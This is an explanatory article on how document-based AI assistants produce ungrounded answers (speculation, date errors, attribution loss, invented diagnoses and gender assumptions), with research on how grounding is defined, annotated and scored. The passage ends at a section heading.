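# Ungrounded answers in document-based assistants: speculation, date errors and unsupported inference

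## What document-based assistants do and how their answers go wrong

A document-based assistant is a program that answers questions about texts someone has given it, or summarises them. The texts may be a single contract or a company's whole internal library. The assistant uses a large language model, a system that has learned to continue text from an enormous body of writing. An ordinary chatbot may draw on anything it learned in training, but users expect a document-based assistant to keep to the texts it was given, called the source documents. An answer is ungrounded when it states something the source documents do not support.

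Companies use document-based assistants for customer support chats and staff help desks. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a service that looks for ungrounded text, also lists uses such as summarising medical news and research papers and helping students prepare for tests. Health and social care services use a similar tool, the AI scribe, which transcribes a conversation and turns the transcript into a note or a letter. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 UK local authorities used one such tool in 2025. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, the health service in England had 27 different scribes by August 2026.

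### How the documents reach the model

Language models process text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words are usually one token each, while rare words are split into several. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* gives the example "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn", which is nine tokens including the full stop. "Chuck" is a single token, but "Mangione" is split into "Mang" and "ione".

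The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can use while it produces an answer. The instructions, the question, the documents, the earlier conversation and the answer all have to fit in it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the text the model learned from in training. The newest Claude models have a window of a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages by Anthropic's rule of thumb of 500 pages to 200,000 tokens.

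So a small collection can simply go in whole. This has a price, since accuracy and recall fall as the window fills (developers call this "context rot"), but at least every sentence is there. A larger collection needs retrieval, a search step that picks out passages and passes only those to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* sets out the usual procedure:

1. A program cuts each document into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens.
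2. A second model, the embedding model, converts each chunk into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these.
3. When a question comes in, the system converts it in the same way and looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest.
4. The system adds the best matches to the question, and the language model answers from them.

Chunk sizes vary. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens with an overlap of 400, so most of the text appears in two chunks, and a sentence cut off at the edge of one chunk is whole in the other.

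Searching by meaning finds text that a word search would miss. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares only the word "the" with the question, and OpenAI scores it at 0% on word overlap and 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on word overlap but only 28% on meaning. Searching by meaning is weaker on exact strings such as error codes, so many systems also run a word search.

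Retrieval can fail by missing the relevant passage or by returning it without the context needed to interpret it. In Anthropic's tests, embedding search alone left 5.7% of the relevant material out of the top 20 chunks. Anthropic illustrates the second failure with a chunk from a financial filing that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The chunk doesn't include the company's name or the quarter, which may appear at the top of the filing, in a chunk that the search did not return.

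Some products use both routes. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, Claude's Projects feature loads a user's files whole until they approach the limit of the context window, then switches to search. Anthropic states that the quality of the answers stays the same, but after the switch the model works from excerpts, so it can receive a sentence like the one about revenue without the text around it.

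### How the model produces an answer

With the documents in place, the model generates its answer one token at a time. It calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The system picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again with the longer text. For an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

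P(answer | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × P(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

The source documents appear in this formula only as part of "input". They make some continuations far more probable than others, which is why these assistants work as well as they do. But no step in the loop checks whether the documents support a given token. Suppose the model has the bare sentence about revenue and has begun its answer with "In the second quarter of". A year is by far the most likely continuation, so the model will probably produce one, whether or not the chunk contains one. A better-trained model may instead remark that the passage gives no date, but it produces that remark through the same calculation.

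*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) points out that retrieval reduces invented content but does not eliminate it. Readers cannot tell from the wording which part of an answer is invented. The paper cites an answer about a criminal case: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the 15 years but not the arrest date. Because only part of the sentence is supported, anyone checking it has to split it into claims, meaning single statements that can be checked separately.

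### Grounded and true

A claim can be true or false whether or not the documents support it. For example, an assistant might be answering from a museum leaflet about the Battle of Hastings, which took place in 1066.

- Grounded and true: the leaflet gives the date as 1066, and so does the answer.
- Grounded and false: the leaflet has a misprint, 1065, and the answer repeats it.
- Ungrounded and true: the leaflet describes the battle without dating it, and the answer supplies 1066 from the model's training.
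- Ungrounded and false: the leaflet gives 1066 and the answer gives 1065.

People find it hardest to count an ungrounded answer as a fault when the answer is true. In a museum, it hardly is a fault. In a law firm or a clinic, the user has usually asked what a particular file contains, and they can't tell a correct addition from an incorrect one without doing the reading that the assistant was supposed to save them.

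Even people who work on the problem treat the two properties as one. Microsoft uses "ungroundedness" for both "non-factual" statements and statements that misreport the source. In one of its examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the assistant answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Microsoft's service flags the 5% and corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." That matches the figure in the source, but it may well be false for a customer who asks two years later, and the correction omits the date, from which the customer could have seen that the figure was old.

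### A memo and a faulty answer

Most ungrounded claims are smaller than a wrong interest rate. Here is an invented memo:

> From: A. Rahman. Thursday 12 March 2026. The trial of the new intake form ends next Friday. Two of the five clinics have asked to leave it. Dr Lee says the form slows the nurses down. Final reports are due 03/04/2026.

On 6 December 2026 somebody asks an assistant to summarise it, and gets this:

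> Mr Rahman, who runs the trial and is disappointed with it, says it will end on 11 December because the form slows nurses down. Most clinics are unhappy. Reports were due on 4 March.

It is a fluent summary, on topic, and a busy reader would probably accept it. It contains at least eight faults.

| Words in the answer | What the memo has | Fault | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr Rahman" | "A. Rahman" | Assumed gender | Speculation |
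| "who runs the trial" | Rahman's name as sender | Assumed role | Speculation |
| "is disappointed with it" | Nothing about Rahman's feelings | Assumed feeling | Speculation |
| "will end on 11 December" | "next Friday", written on 12 March | Wrong anchor date | Wrong date |
| "because" | An end date and a complaint, with no link between them | Invented cause | Unsupported conclusion |
| "the form slows nurses down" | Dr Lee's opinion, under Dr Lee's name | Attribution loss | Unsupported conclusion |
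| "Most clinics are unhappy" | Two of five have asked to leave | Inflated quantity | Unsupported conclusion |
| "due on 4 March" | 03/04/2026 | Swapped day and month | Wrong date |

Speculation is guesswork about people and purposes: who somebody is, what they feel or intend, what a document is for. Rahman may well be a man, and people who send memos like this one often do run the trial. Those guesses could turn out true, and they would still be ungrounded, because nothing in the memo settles them. The disappointment is a worse guess. Rahman reports two pieces of bad news in a flat tone, and the answer turns the news into a mood. (Developers know this habit well enough that Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* contain written rules against it.)

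The date errors have different causes. To interpret "next Friday", a reader needs the anchor date, which is the day to count from. Rahman wrote on a Thursday, 12 March, so most people would take it to mean 20 March, and a few would take it to mean the next day, 13 March. The assistant counted from the day of the question instead, so its date is nine months late. The deadline error comes from ambiguous notation, since 03/04 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. The memo almost certainly means 3 April, because Rahman wrote that the reports "are due" when 4 March had already passed. By December both dates were in the past, so "were due" looks natural with either one.

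Unsupported conclusions come from faulty inferences about what the memo contains. Rahman gives no reason for the trial ending. It may be ending because its time is up, but the word "because" turns two neighbouring facts into an explanation. The same clause also states Dr Lee's opinion as fact, as if Rahman had vouched for it. Two out of five clinics is not "most". The other three may be unhappy too and not have said so, but the memo offers no evidence of that.

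A grounded answer is plainer. For example, it would report that A. Rahman wrote on 12 March 2026 that the trial of the new intake form would end "next Friday", probably 20 March. According to the memo, two of the five clinics had asked to leave, Dr Lee said the form slowed the nurses down, and final reports were due on 03/04/2026, most likely 3 April. This answer uses "probably" and "most likely" because the memo's dates are ambiguous, and it includes nothing about Rahman beyond the name.

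### A false diagnosis in a patient's record

Errors like these can spread once they are in a real file. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported in Fortune on a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he had never been diagnosed with diabetes. When he obtained his records, he found an entry "generated by Annie AI", a tool from Anima Health that reads incoming documents for a doctors' practice and suggests a summary to a member of staff.

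The entry in the patient's medical record appeared around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and several medicines with doses. The address on it was a "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City". Fortune checked the entry against several of his other medical records, which contradicted it.

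The harm was modest: an evening's worry, an unnecessary invitation and a false medical history that somebody had to find. Fortune presumes, but has not proved, that the false entry led to the invitation. Dr Matthew Noble, a health service representative, blamed a "one-off case of human error". By his account, the staff member reviewing the summary noticed the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Another health service employee told Fortune that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when the summaries going in are completely inaccurate. The two explanations are compatible. Human review was the only safeguard between the tool and the record, and it failed even on an error as obvious as an address in Health City. A reviewer would find an error like "Mr Rahman" much harder to catch.

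*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes another case, in which a patient who had agreed to AI transcription later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Social workers told Parker and colleagues that they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in their tools' output. Some workers spent a few minutes checking each document, and others spent hours.

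Checking may also be less reliable than it sounds, even when the reviewer witnessed the events being summarized. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian and later gave them an AI-generated summary that was accurate for some and misleading for others. Those who read the misleading version were significantly less likely to recall the original event correctly. Because the experiment used a video rather than a document, it applies most directly to AI scribes, where a doctor or social worker checks a note against their own memory of a conversation. A reviewer who has the source text can at least reread it.

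## When an answer counts as supported by its documents

Anyone who checks an answer against its source documents has to decide how far a claim may depart from the original wording. Almost everyone would accept a summary of Rahman's memo that says "withdraw" where Rahman wrote "leave", and reject one that adds a budget. Claims between these two are harder to judge. The list below orders seven claims about the memo by how much the reader has to add to what it says.

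| Kind of support | Claim about the memo | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "Two of the five clinics have asked to leave it." | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Two of the five clinics have requested to withdraw from the trial. | Ordinary English |
| Entailment | At least one clinic has asked to leave. | A step of logic |
| Arithmetic or combined passages | Forty per cent of the clinics have asked to leave. | A calculation |
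| Entailment with common knowledge | The trial ends in March 2026. | The calendar, and how people use "next Friday" |
| Plausible guess | Dr Lee works at one of the clinics that asked to leave. | A hunch |
| Bare invention | The trial cost £40,000. | Everything |

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. The memo alone entails the first four claims. The fifth follows from the memo and a calendar, because both readings of "next Friday" (13 and 20 March) fall in March. The last two don't follow from the memo even with a calendar.

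Checkers also use entailment to reach one of three verdicts. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a claim is supported when the retrieved passages contain enough evidence to entail it, refuted when they contain enough to contradict it, and ungrounded when it may be true but the passages don't support it. "No clinic has asked to leave" contradicts the memo, so it is not on the ladder.

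Even the inferences closest to the text involve some interpretation. If a memo says that two of five clinics have asked to leave, concluding that three have not means reading "two" as "exactly two". If four had asked, it would still be literally true that two had. But people don't normally write memos that way, so a checker shouldn't object to the inference.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the levels of a similar scale. Here, D is the document, E is knowledge of the outside world, s is a sentence in the summary, and ⊨ means "entails".

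- Explicitly supported: D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
- Implicitly supported: D ⊨ s, but something in s has no such equivalent.
- Out-dependent: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- Fabricated: D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not entail it.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ not-s.

Another label, "ambiguous", covers sentences whose class depends on how one reads them. Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models. They classed 61% as explicitly supported, 13% as implicitly supported, 9% as out-dependent and about 15% as fabricated or contradicting. So the verdict on more than a fifth of the sentences depends on how much inference the checker allows.

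One out-dependent sentence came from a summary of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article said he first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986, and the summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who don't know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket would see this as a new claim rather than a paraphrase.

### Reading 03/04/2026 as 3 April

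The deadline in the memo is a harder case than the end of the trial, because its two possible readings, 3 April and 4 March, are a month apart. The words "are due" favour 3 April, since 4 March had already passed when Rahman wrote them. The trial was also still running, so a 4 March deadline would have required final reports before it had finished. 3 April 2026 was Good Friday, a public holiday in Britain, which counts slightly against that reading. But it is also exactly two weeks after 20 March, and people do set deadlines by counting weeks.

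Rahman might have mistyped the date or pasted the line from an older memo, so this isn't proof. But 4 March makes sense only if something like that happened, and a reader rarely gets better evidence about a date in an ordinary document. Dr Lee's workplace is different because Lee could work at a clinic that wants to stay, or at none of the five, even if the memo contains no mistakes.

So 3 April is a defensible inference. An assistant can make it easy to check by giving the original date and the reason, as in "due 03/04/2026, presumably 3 April, since 4 March had already passed".

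### Competing definitions

Researchers usually call unsupported content a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information "not directly inferable from the input document". Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

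The paper's main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London. One system called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". This error is intrinsic because it uses words from the article to make a claim the article doesn't make. Another system added that the election was in 2016. This addition is extrinsic because the date, though correct, wasn't in the article.

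"Intrinsic" only loosely matches "contradicted", and "extrinsic" only loosely matches "unsupported". For example, the article did not rule out that Goldsmith had stood before. Later researchers have also redefined the terms. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of test cases for hallucination detectors, uses "intrinsic" only for claims that the passage contradicts and "extrinsic" only for additions that are also not factual. By that definition, the correct "2016" is not an extrinsic hallucination. Anyone comparing rates from two papers has to check which definition each one used.

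In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which people can apply intuitively. The checker first rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The checker then puts "According to the source" in front, and the sentence passes if "a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the result.

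The source in this example gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the release, November 1968, but no age. The sentence passes anyway, so AIS permits date arithmetic. A harder example gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes, which is the correct sum of three films' running times (178, 179 and 201 minutes), but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list it as a difficult case and do not say whether it passes.

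The level of confidence and the imaginary hearer in the AIS definition are both adjustable. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators are not generic hearers, since only some know what a green jacket is. That objection is fair, though Rashkin and colleagues had already acknowledged that culture and expertise would affect the judgments. They told their annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text.

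Microsoft's templates for developers are much stricter. They count a summary as grounded only if the document "explicitly" mentions all the information in every sentence, and "no inferred information is added". Taken literally, this standard excludes "forty per cent of the clinics" and even "at least one clinic". A separate instruction not to "assume or change dates and times" would exclude 3 April.

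Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content, has a similar rule in its test prompt: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A trained classifier then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Whether a correct inference counts against a model therefore depends on the classifier.

*RankJudge* (2026) uses one of the more permissive standards. It generates conversations for testing model judges, which are language models instructed to check other models' answers. Its grounding prompt accepts "reasonable inferences or synthesis across multiple context statements", but not "unsupported extrapolation". It doesn't explain how to distinguish the two.

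All of these rules accept a paraphrase of the memo and reject the invented £40,000. They also reject the guess about Dr Lee's workplace, although a lenient judge might accept it under *RankJudge*. The rules differ on the middle of the ladder. "Forty per cent of the clinics" passes under Maynez and colleagues, AIS and *RankJudge*, but fails under Microsoft's rule. "The trial ends in March 2026" also fails under Microsoft's rule, and under the others the result depends on whether the checker treats the calendar as common knowledge.

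### Strict and permissive rules

The best argument for a strict rule is that anyone can check whether an answer meets it. A reader who doubts that two clinics have asked to leave can find the sentence in the memo, without expertise and without trusting the assistant's reasoning. Some evidence suggests that explicit support is also easier for machines to check. Ding and colleagues had several models sort sentences into their classes, then kept only the sentences in the better-supported ones. Stricter cut-offs let through fewer unfaithful sentences. The best system, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages, reduced the unfaithful share to below 4% while still keeping more than 60% of the sentences.

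A strict standard makes the assistant refuse questions it could answer correctly. Suppose somebody asks on 6 December 2026 whether the deadline for the final reports has passed. The deadline, 03/04/2026, has passed whether it means 3 April or 4 March. But Rahman never wrote that it had passed, so an assistant that must add "no inferred information" can only repeat the date.

*Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats the standard of support as a design choice. Under what it calls hard grounding, a system must support, cite, revise or withhold every claim. This makes answers easier to audit, but the system may answer fewer questions when the search misses a passage or the automatic check makes a mistake. Summaries are also hard to ground strictly. Vectara's prompt limits them to 20% of the original length, which is hard to meet without combining or generalising anything.

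The argument for a permissive rule is that people ask for totals, comparisons and consequences, and a document often contains the facts needed to work these out without stating the result. Maynez and colleagues go further and defend adding true information from outside the document, pointing out that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game.

Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were false, which shows the risk, though those systems are long obsolete and the figure is weak evidence about current models. Checkers also differ on what counts as "reasonable", so two people can apply the same permissive rule and reach opposite conclusions.

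The choice of rule can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues compared ten models on deliberately difficult cases. When they counted only harmful or misleading additions, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries failed, and the model tied for third place. When they also counted disputed and harmless additions, 83% failed and it dropped to seventh.

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, tries a middle course for AI agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Each claim gets a weight according to its evidence: close to 1 for a direct observation, less for an inference. Leaving out an extra class for claims that offer a second, compatible explanation, the score is

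S = W(supported) / (W(supported) + W(unsupported) + ρ × W(contradicted))

W is the total weight of the claims in a class, and ρ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how heavily contradictions count. Suppose an answer has three supported claims and one unsupported claim, all of weight 1. Then S = 3/4 = 0.75. If one of the supported claims is an inference with a weight of 0.5, S falls to 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

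The idea is attractive, but an answer made entirely of supported inferences still scores 1, because the same weights appear in the numerator and the denominator. For the same reason, an unsupported inference lowers the score less than an unsupported observation does. In a trial on 50 cases, Kamelhar could not distinguish the weighted score from one that treated all evidence alike, though the short claims in that dataset involved little variety of evidence.

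For most document work, a simpler compromise is to allow inferences as long as the answer shows them. The user can then check the passage and the reasoning separately, as with the deadline in the memo.

### Where annotators disagree

Bao and colleagues label a span "questionable" when it is "not clearly a hallucination" and its classification may depend on who is judging. A "benign" span is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. Any other clear hallucination is "unwanted". The benign label conflicts with Maynez and colleagues' definition, under which nothing that follows from the document is a hallucination.

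Eleven people, most of them specialists, annotated 750 summaries, with two or three assigned to each. The team measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Classes compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

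Agreement was much lower before the annotators discussed their differences. When they first labelled the summaries alone, alpha could be as low as 0. In the discussion, they were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Bao and colleagues also deliberately chose hard cases, using passages on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

Discussion among annotators doesn't catch every unsupported claim, since they can all supply the same missing fact without noticing. Ding and colleagues re-examined a FaithBench passage about the shortlist for the Booker Prize, a literary award. The passage identified the year only as the prize's 46th, but the summary called it the 2014 shortlist, and every FaithBench annotator had marked that sentence consistent.

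Small additions like this are known to cause disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes earlier research in which people judged whether one sentence implied another. When the second sentence added a little plausible but unstated information, some accepted it as implied and others applied a stricter standard. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An article reported that a boy's parents had rescued him from a pit before firefighters arrived. The summary said they "jumped in and pulled him to safety". They probably did jump in, but they could have used a rope.

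Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists check 770 summary sentences about council meetings for ambiguity. They found 131 ambiguous sentences (17%) and attributed 29% of those to implicit reasoning. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 test cases from 14 existing collections. They used models to pick out 344 suspicious cases, which human annotators then reviewed in pairs. The pairs initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. The team eventually classed 159 cases as ambiguous and 117 as mislabelled, together about 16% of the whole set. Some apparent disagreement over standards is therefore labelling error.

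Annotators disagree mostly about the degree of support. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users, three annotators labelled 105 claims as supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. In 32% of the pairings, one annotator chose "supported" where the other chose "partially supported". They almost never disagreed about whether a claim was contradicted, with agreement of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

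Experts can also disagree about whether a document supports an answer. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators with training in French civil law judged whether courts had applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of cases, which is modest for a yes-or-no question. One answered yes 67% of the time and the other 50%. A lawyer might well ask a document-based assistant the same question. A strict rule would forbid any answer, while under a permissive rule, whether the answer counted as supported would depend on who checked it.

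### Scoring claims and scoring answers

Once a checker has a verdict on each claim, there are two common ways to turn the verdicts into a score.

Claim-level score = supported claims / all claims

Answer-level score = answers in which every claim is supported / all answers

The share of claims that are supported and the share of answers that are fully supported can give very different impressions of the same assistant. If an answer contains n claims, and each is supported with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is supported with probability pⁿ. For ten claims at 98% each, that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With twenty claims it falls to 67%, and with fifty to 36%. A clinic filing ten-claim notes would therefore find an unsupported claim in nearly one note out of five, even if the developer had accurately advertised that 98% of claims are supported.

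Real errors tend to cluster, which affects how many answers are fully grounded. If 100 answers make ten claims each and 20 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the claim-level score is 98% however the errors are distributed. But 80% of the answers are fully grounded if the unsupported claims are in 20 different answers, and 98% are if those claims fill just two answers.

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports this gap in tests of four systems that answer questions from records of past conversations. The systems scored similarly at the claim level, with 89.6% to 93.3% of claims supported, but ranged from 62.2% to 82.3% at the answer level. When the researchers counted only the core claims, which make up the answer itself, the answer-level range narrowed to 75.8% to 82.3%, so much of the difference came from extra detail around the answer.

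Rashkin and colleagues use the answer-level score, the stricter of the two, under which an output fails if any part of it fails. People don't naturally judge that way. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries, each summary with a single overall label from humans. Five language models scored every sentence separately, and the study compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score and with its average. If humans applied the strict rule, their labels should follow the lowest score. On two of the collections, the labels followed the average more closely than the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five models.

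Zhang and colleagues also checked some of the summaries that human annotators had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. Between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, depending on the collection, though the samples were small. Many annotators therefore seem to label a summary "faithful" when it is only mostly faithful. Developers often rank detectors by how well they agree with such labels, so a detector can rank first by also passing summaries that are only mostly faithful.

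## Speculation about authors, users and the purpose of a document

An answer can report everything in a document correctly and still include a guess about its author. The faulty summary of Rahman's memo guessed at the author's gender, role and mood. Assistants also guess about people's backgrounds and intentions, a document's intended readers, and the user asking the question. Nothing in the memo supports any of the examples below.

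| What the assistant guesses | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | "Mr Rahman" | A title or a pronoun |
| Role | "Rahman, who runs the trial" | A job title, or a line about who is in charge |
| Background | "Rahman, a former nurse" | A statement about Rahman's career |
| Mood | "Rahman is disappointed" | Words that express the feeling |
| Intention | "Rahman hopes to keep the other three clinics" | A stated aim |
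| Audience or purpose | "A memo to reassure clinic managers" | A list of recipients, or a stated purpose |
| The user's traits | "As a nurse, you will want to know..." | Something the user has said about themselves |

The text supports some guesses better than others. "Final reports are due" suggests that some of the memo's readers have a report to write, so an assistant could fairly say that Rahman was probably writing, at least partly, for people involved in the trial. Saying that Rahman wrote the memo "to reassure clinic managers" goes much further beyond the text, because it attributes a motive to Rahman.

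### A test with 300 documents on TikTok

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three assistants a task that a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Their five questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a specific request for the arguments in a single court case, with testimonies, data and page numbers. They asked each tool every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except for ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

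The tools were ChatGPT running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that cites passages for its answers. Gemini took the whole collection, about 923,000 tokens, into its context window, while the other two used retrieval. One of the researchers checked every answer sentence by sentence.

Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Errors clustered within answers. A faulty Gemini answer had four on average, a faulty NotebookLM answer three and a faulty ChatGPT answer 1.5. Half of the errors were "moderate", meaning clearly false but plausible, and another 14% were "alarming". In one "alarming" case, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, and cited a document that made no such claim.

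Hagar and colleagues classified errors using a borrowed scheme with categories such as wrong numbers and wrong dates. Almost all the errors they found fell under "miscellaneous", so they reread those and found two main patterns.

One kind of ungrounded answer was speculation about the documents. An assistant would describe an article as "written for a general audience", or a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners", when nothing in the text supported this. These remarks often sound harmless and many may be true, but a reporter could use one to decide how much weight a document deserves.

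The other pattern was attribution loss, in which an assistant presents what a named person said or believed as fact. In one case, an assistant presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes the assistant hedged with a phrase like "is seen as", which still leaves out who sees it that way. In the memo example, the same error would be stating that "the form slows nurses down" when Rahman wrote that Dr Lee says so.

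Attribution loss is hard to spot because the words do appear in the source. The memo supports only the claim that Dr Lee made the statement about nurses and the form, but a checker who searches for those terms will find a sentence that looks like a match. The problem is worse in legal documents because a single court file can contain both sides' arguments. An assistant that drops the names can state two contradictory claims as fact, each with a genuine citation.

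### How far the TikTok results go

The study is small, and its documents all concern one topic. It had only one annotator, so there is no measure of agreement on judgments where annotators tend to differ. If the three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still have two or fewer of the 12 faulty answers about 7% of the time by chance, so its advantage is suggestive at best. The tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents, so the advantage can't be attributed to citations, although Hagar and colleagues recommend tools with citations partly on that basis. They describe their own error rates as directional.

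The paper is also inconsistent about how many answers each tool gave. Its methods section lists 10 from ChatGPT, because of the upload limit, and 15 from Gemini, but its results section lists 6 faulty answers out of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 10 for Gemini. The rate is 40% either way. The methods section is probably right, because with 4 faulty answers from ChatGPT and 6 from Gemini, the averages give 36 errors in total (4 × 1.5 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 3), and the 5 alarming ones are 14% of that, as the paper reports. With the counts reversed, there would be 31 errors, and 5 would be 16%.

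Hagar and colleagues report that several of the errors contained fabricated quotations, which are invented facts. This contradicts their conclusion that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". They also tell reporters that facts and entities in the answers are "likely accurate". That may hold for names and numbers, but reporters should still look up every quotation.

### Gender added to rewritten texts

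Even a pronoun can be a guess about a person. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 English speakers write 640 texts about people, with an average length of 66 words. The writers referred to each person by a name, a title, an occupation or a family term, and used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy.

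When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often assigned a gender that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". One writer mentioned a social worker without indicating their gender, and Gemini's version included "the nice lady".

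The models also assumed the gender of the writers themselves. One writer described, in the first person, getting a warning for hunting on national park land, and GPT-4o turned this into a news item about a hunter who "found himself in a confrontation with a park warden". Another looked forward to marrying Kelsey and calling her "my wife". Gemini described Kelsey as making "an honest man" of the writer, apparently assuming that only men marry women. These cases, together with other mistakes such as reading a singular "they" as a plural, made up 2.2% of the data.

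Kotek and colleagues tested rewriting rather than summarising, and both models are now old. But a summary of a letter or memo often changes first person to third in the same way, so the assistant has to replace the author's "I" with another word. It could use "the author", but "he" and "she" are shorter and very common in news writing, which may be part of why models choose them.

Some of the errors reported in *ProText* are debatable. One text used "they" for a woman it called "Mrs. Thompson", and the study counts a change to "she" as misgendering. Most readers would take "Mrs." as good evidence for "she", but the writer's own pronoun is better evidence, and an assistant that follows the source would have kept "they".

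Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) studied summaries in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. They used GPT-4o to generate meeting transcripts, some of which included a participant whose gender could not be determined from the text. Native speakers corrected the transcripts, and GPT-4o summarised them. The study scored gender mistakes, which contradict the transcript, separately from gender assumptions, which fill in a gender the transcript leaves open and are therefore unsupported. Written instructions tailored to each language reduced misgendering in every language tested. GPT-4o also served as a judge, but it did not always agree with human annotators about what counted as misgendering.

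In English, an assistant can avoid the assumption by repeating the name or writing "they". This is harder in languages where nouns, adjectives or verbs also carry gender. A Croatian speaker whom Sitaram and colleagues surveyed compared gender-neutral Croatian to installing "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". The problem rarely comes up in Turkish, which makes no gender distinctions.

Other outputs contain more open speculation. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) reproduces a text in which a model speculates about a nurse's gender, and another in which a model calls someone named Elizabeth a girl despite having the information that Elizabeth uses "he". Researchers sometimes have to guess gender as well. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) describes a way to measure the gender of people who appear in a summary but not in the article. The method counts the pronouns in the person's Wikipedia entry,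 or uses US census data if there is no entry.

### What models can infer from a person's writing

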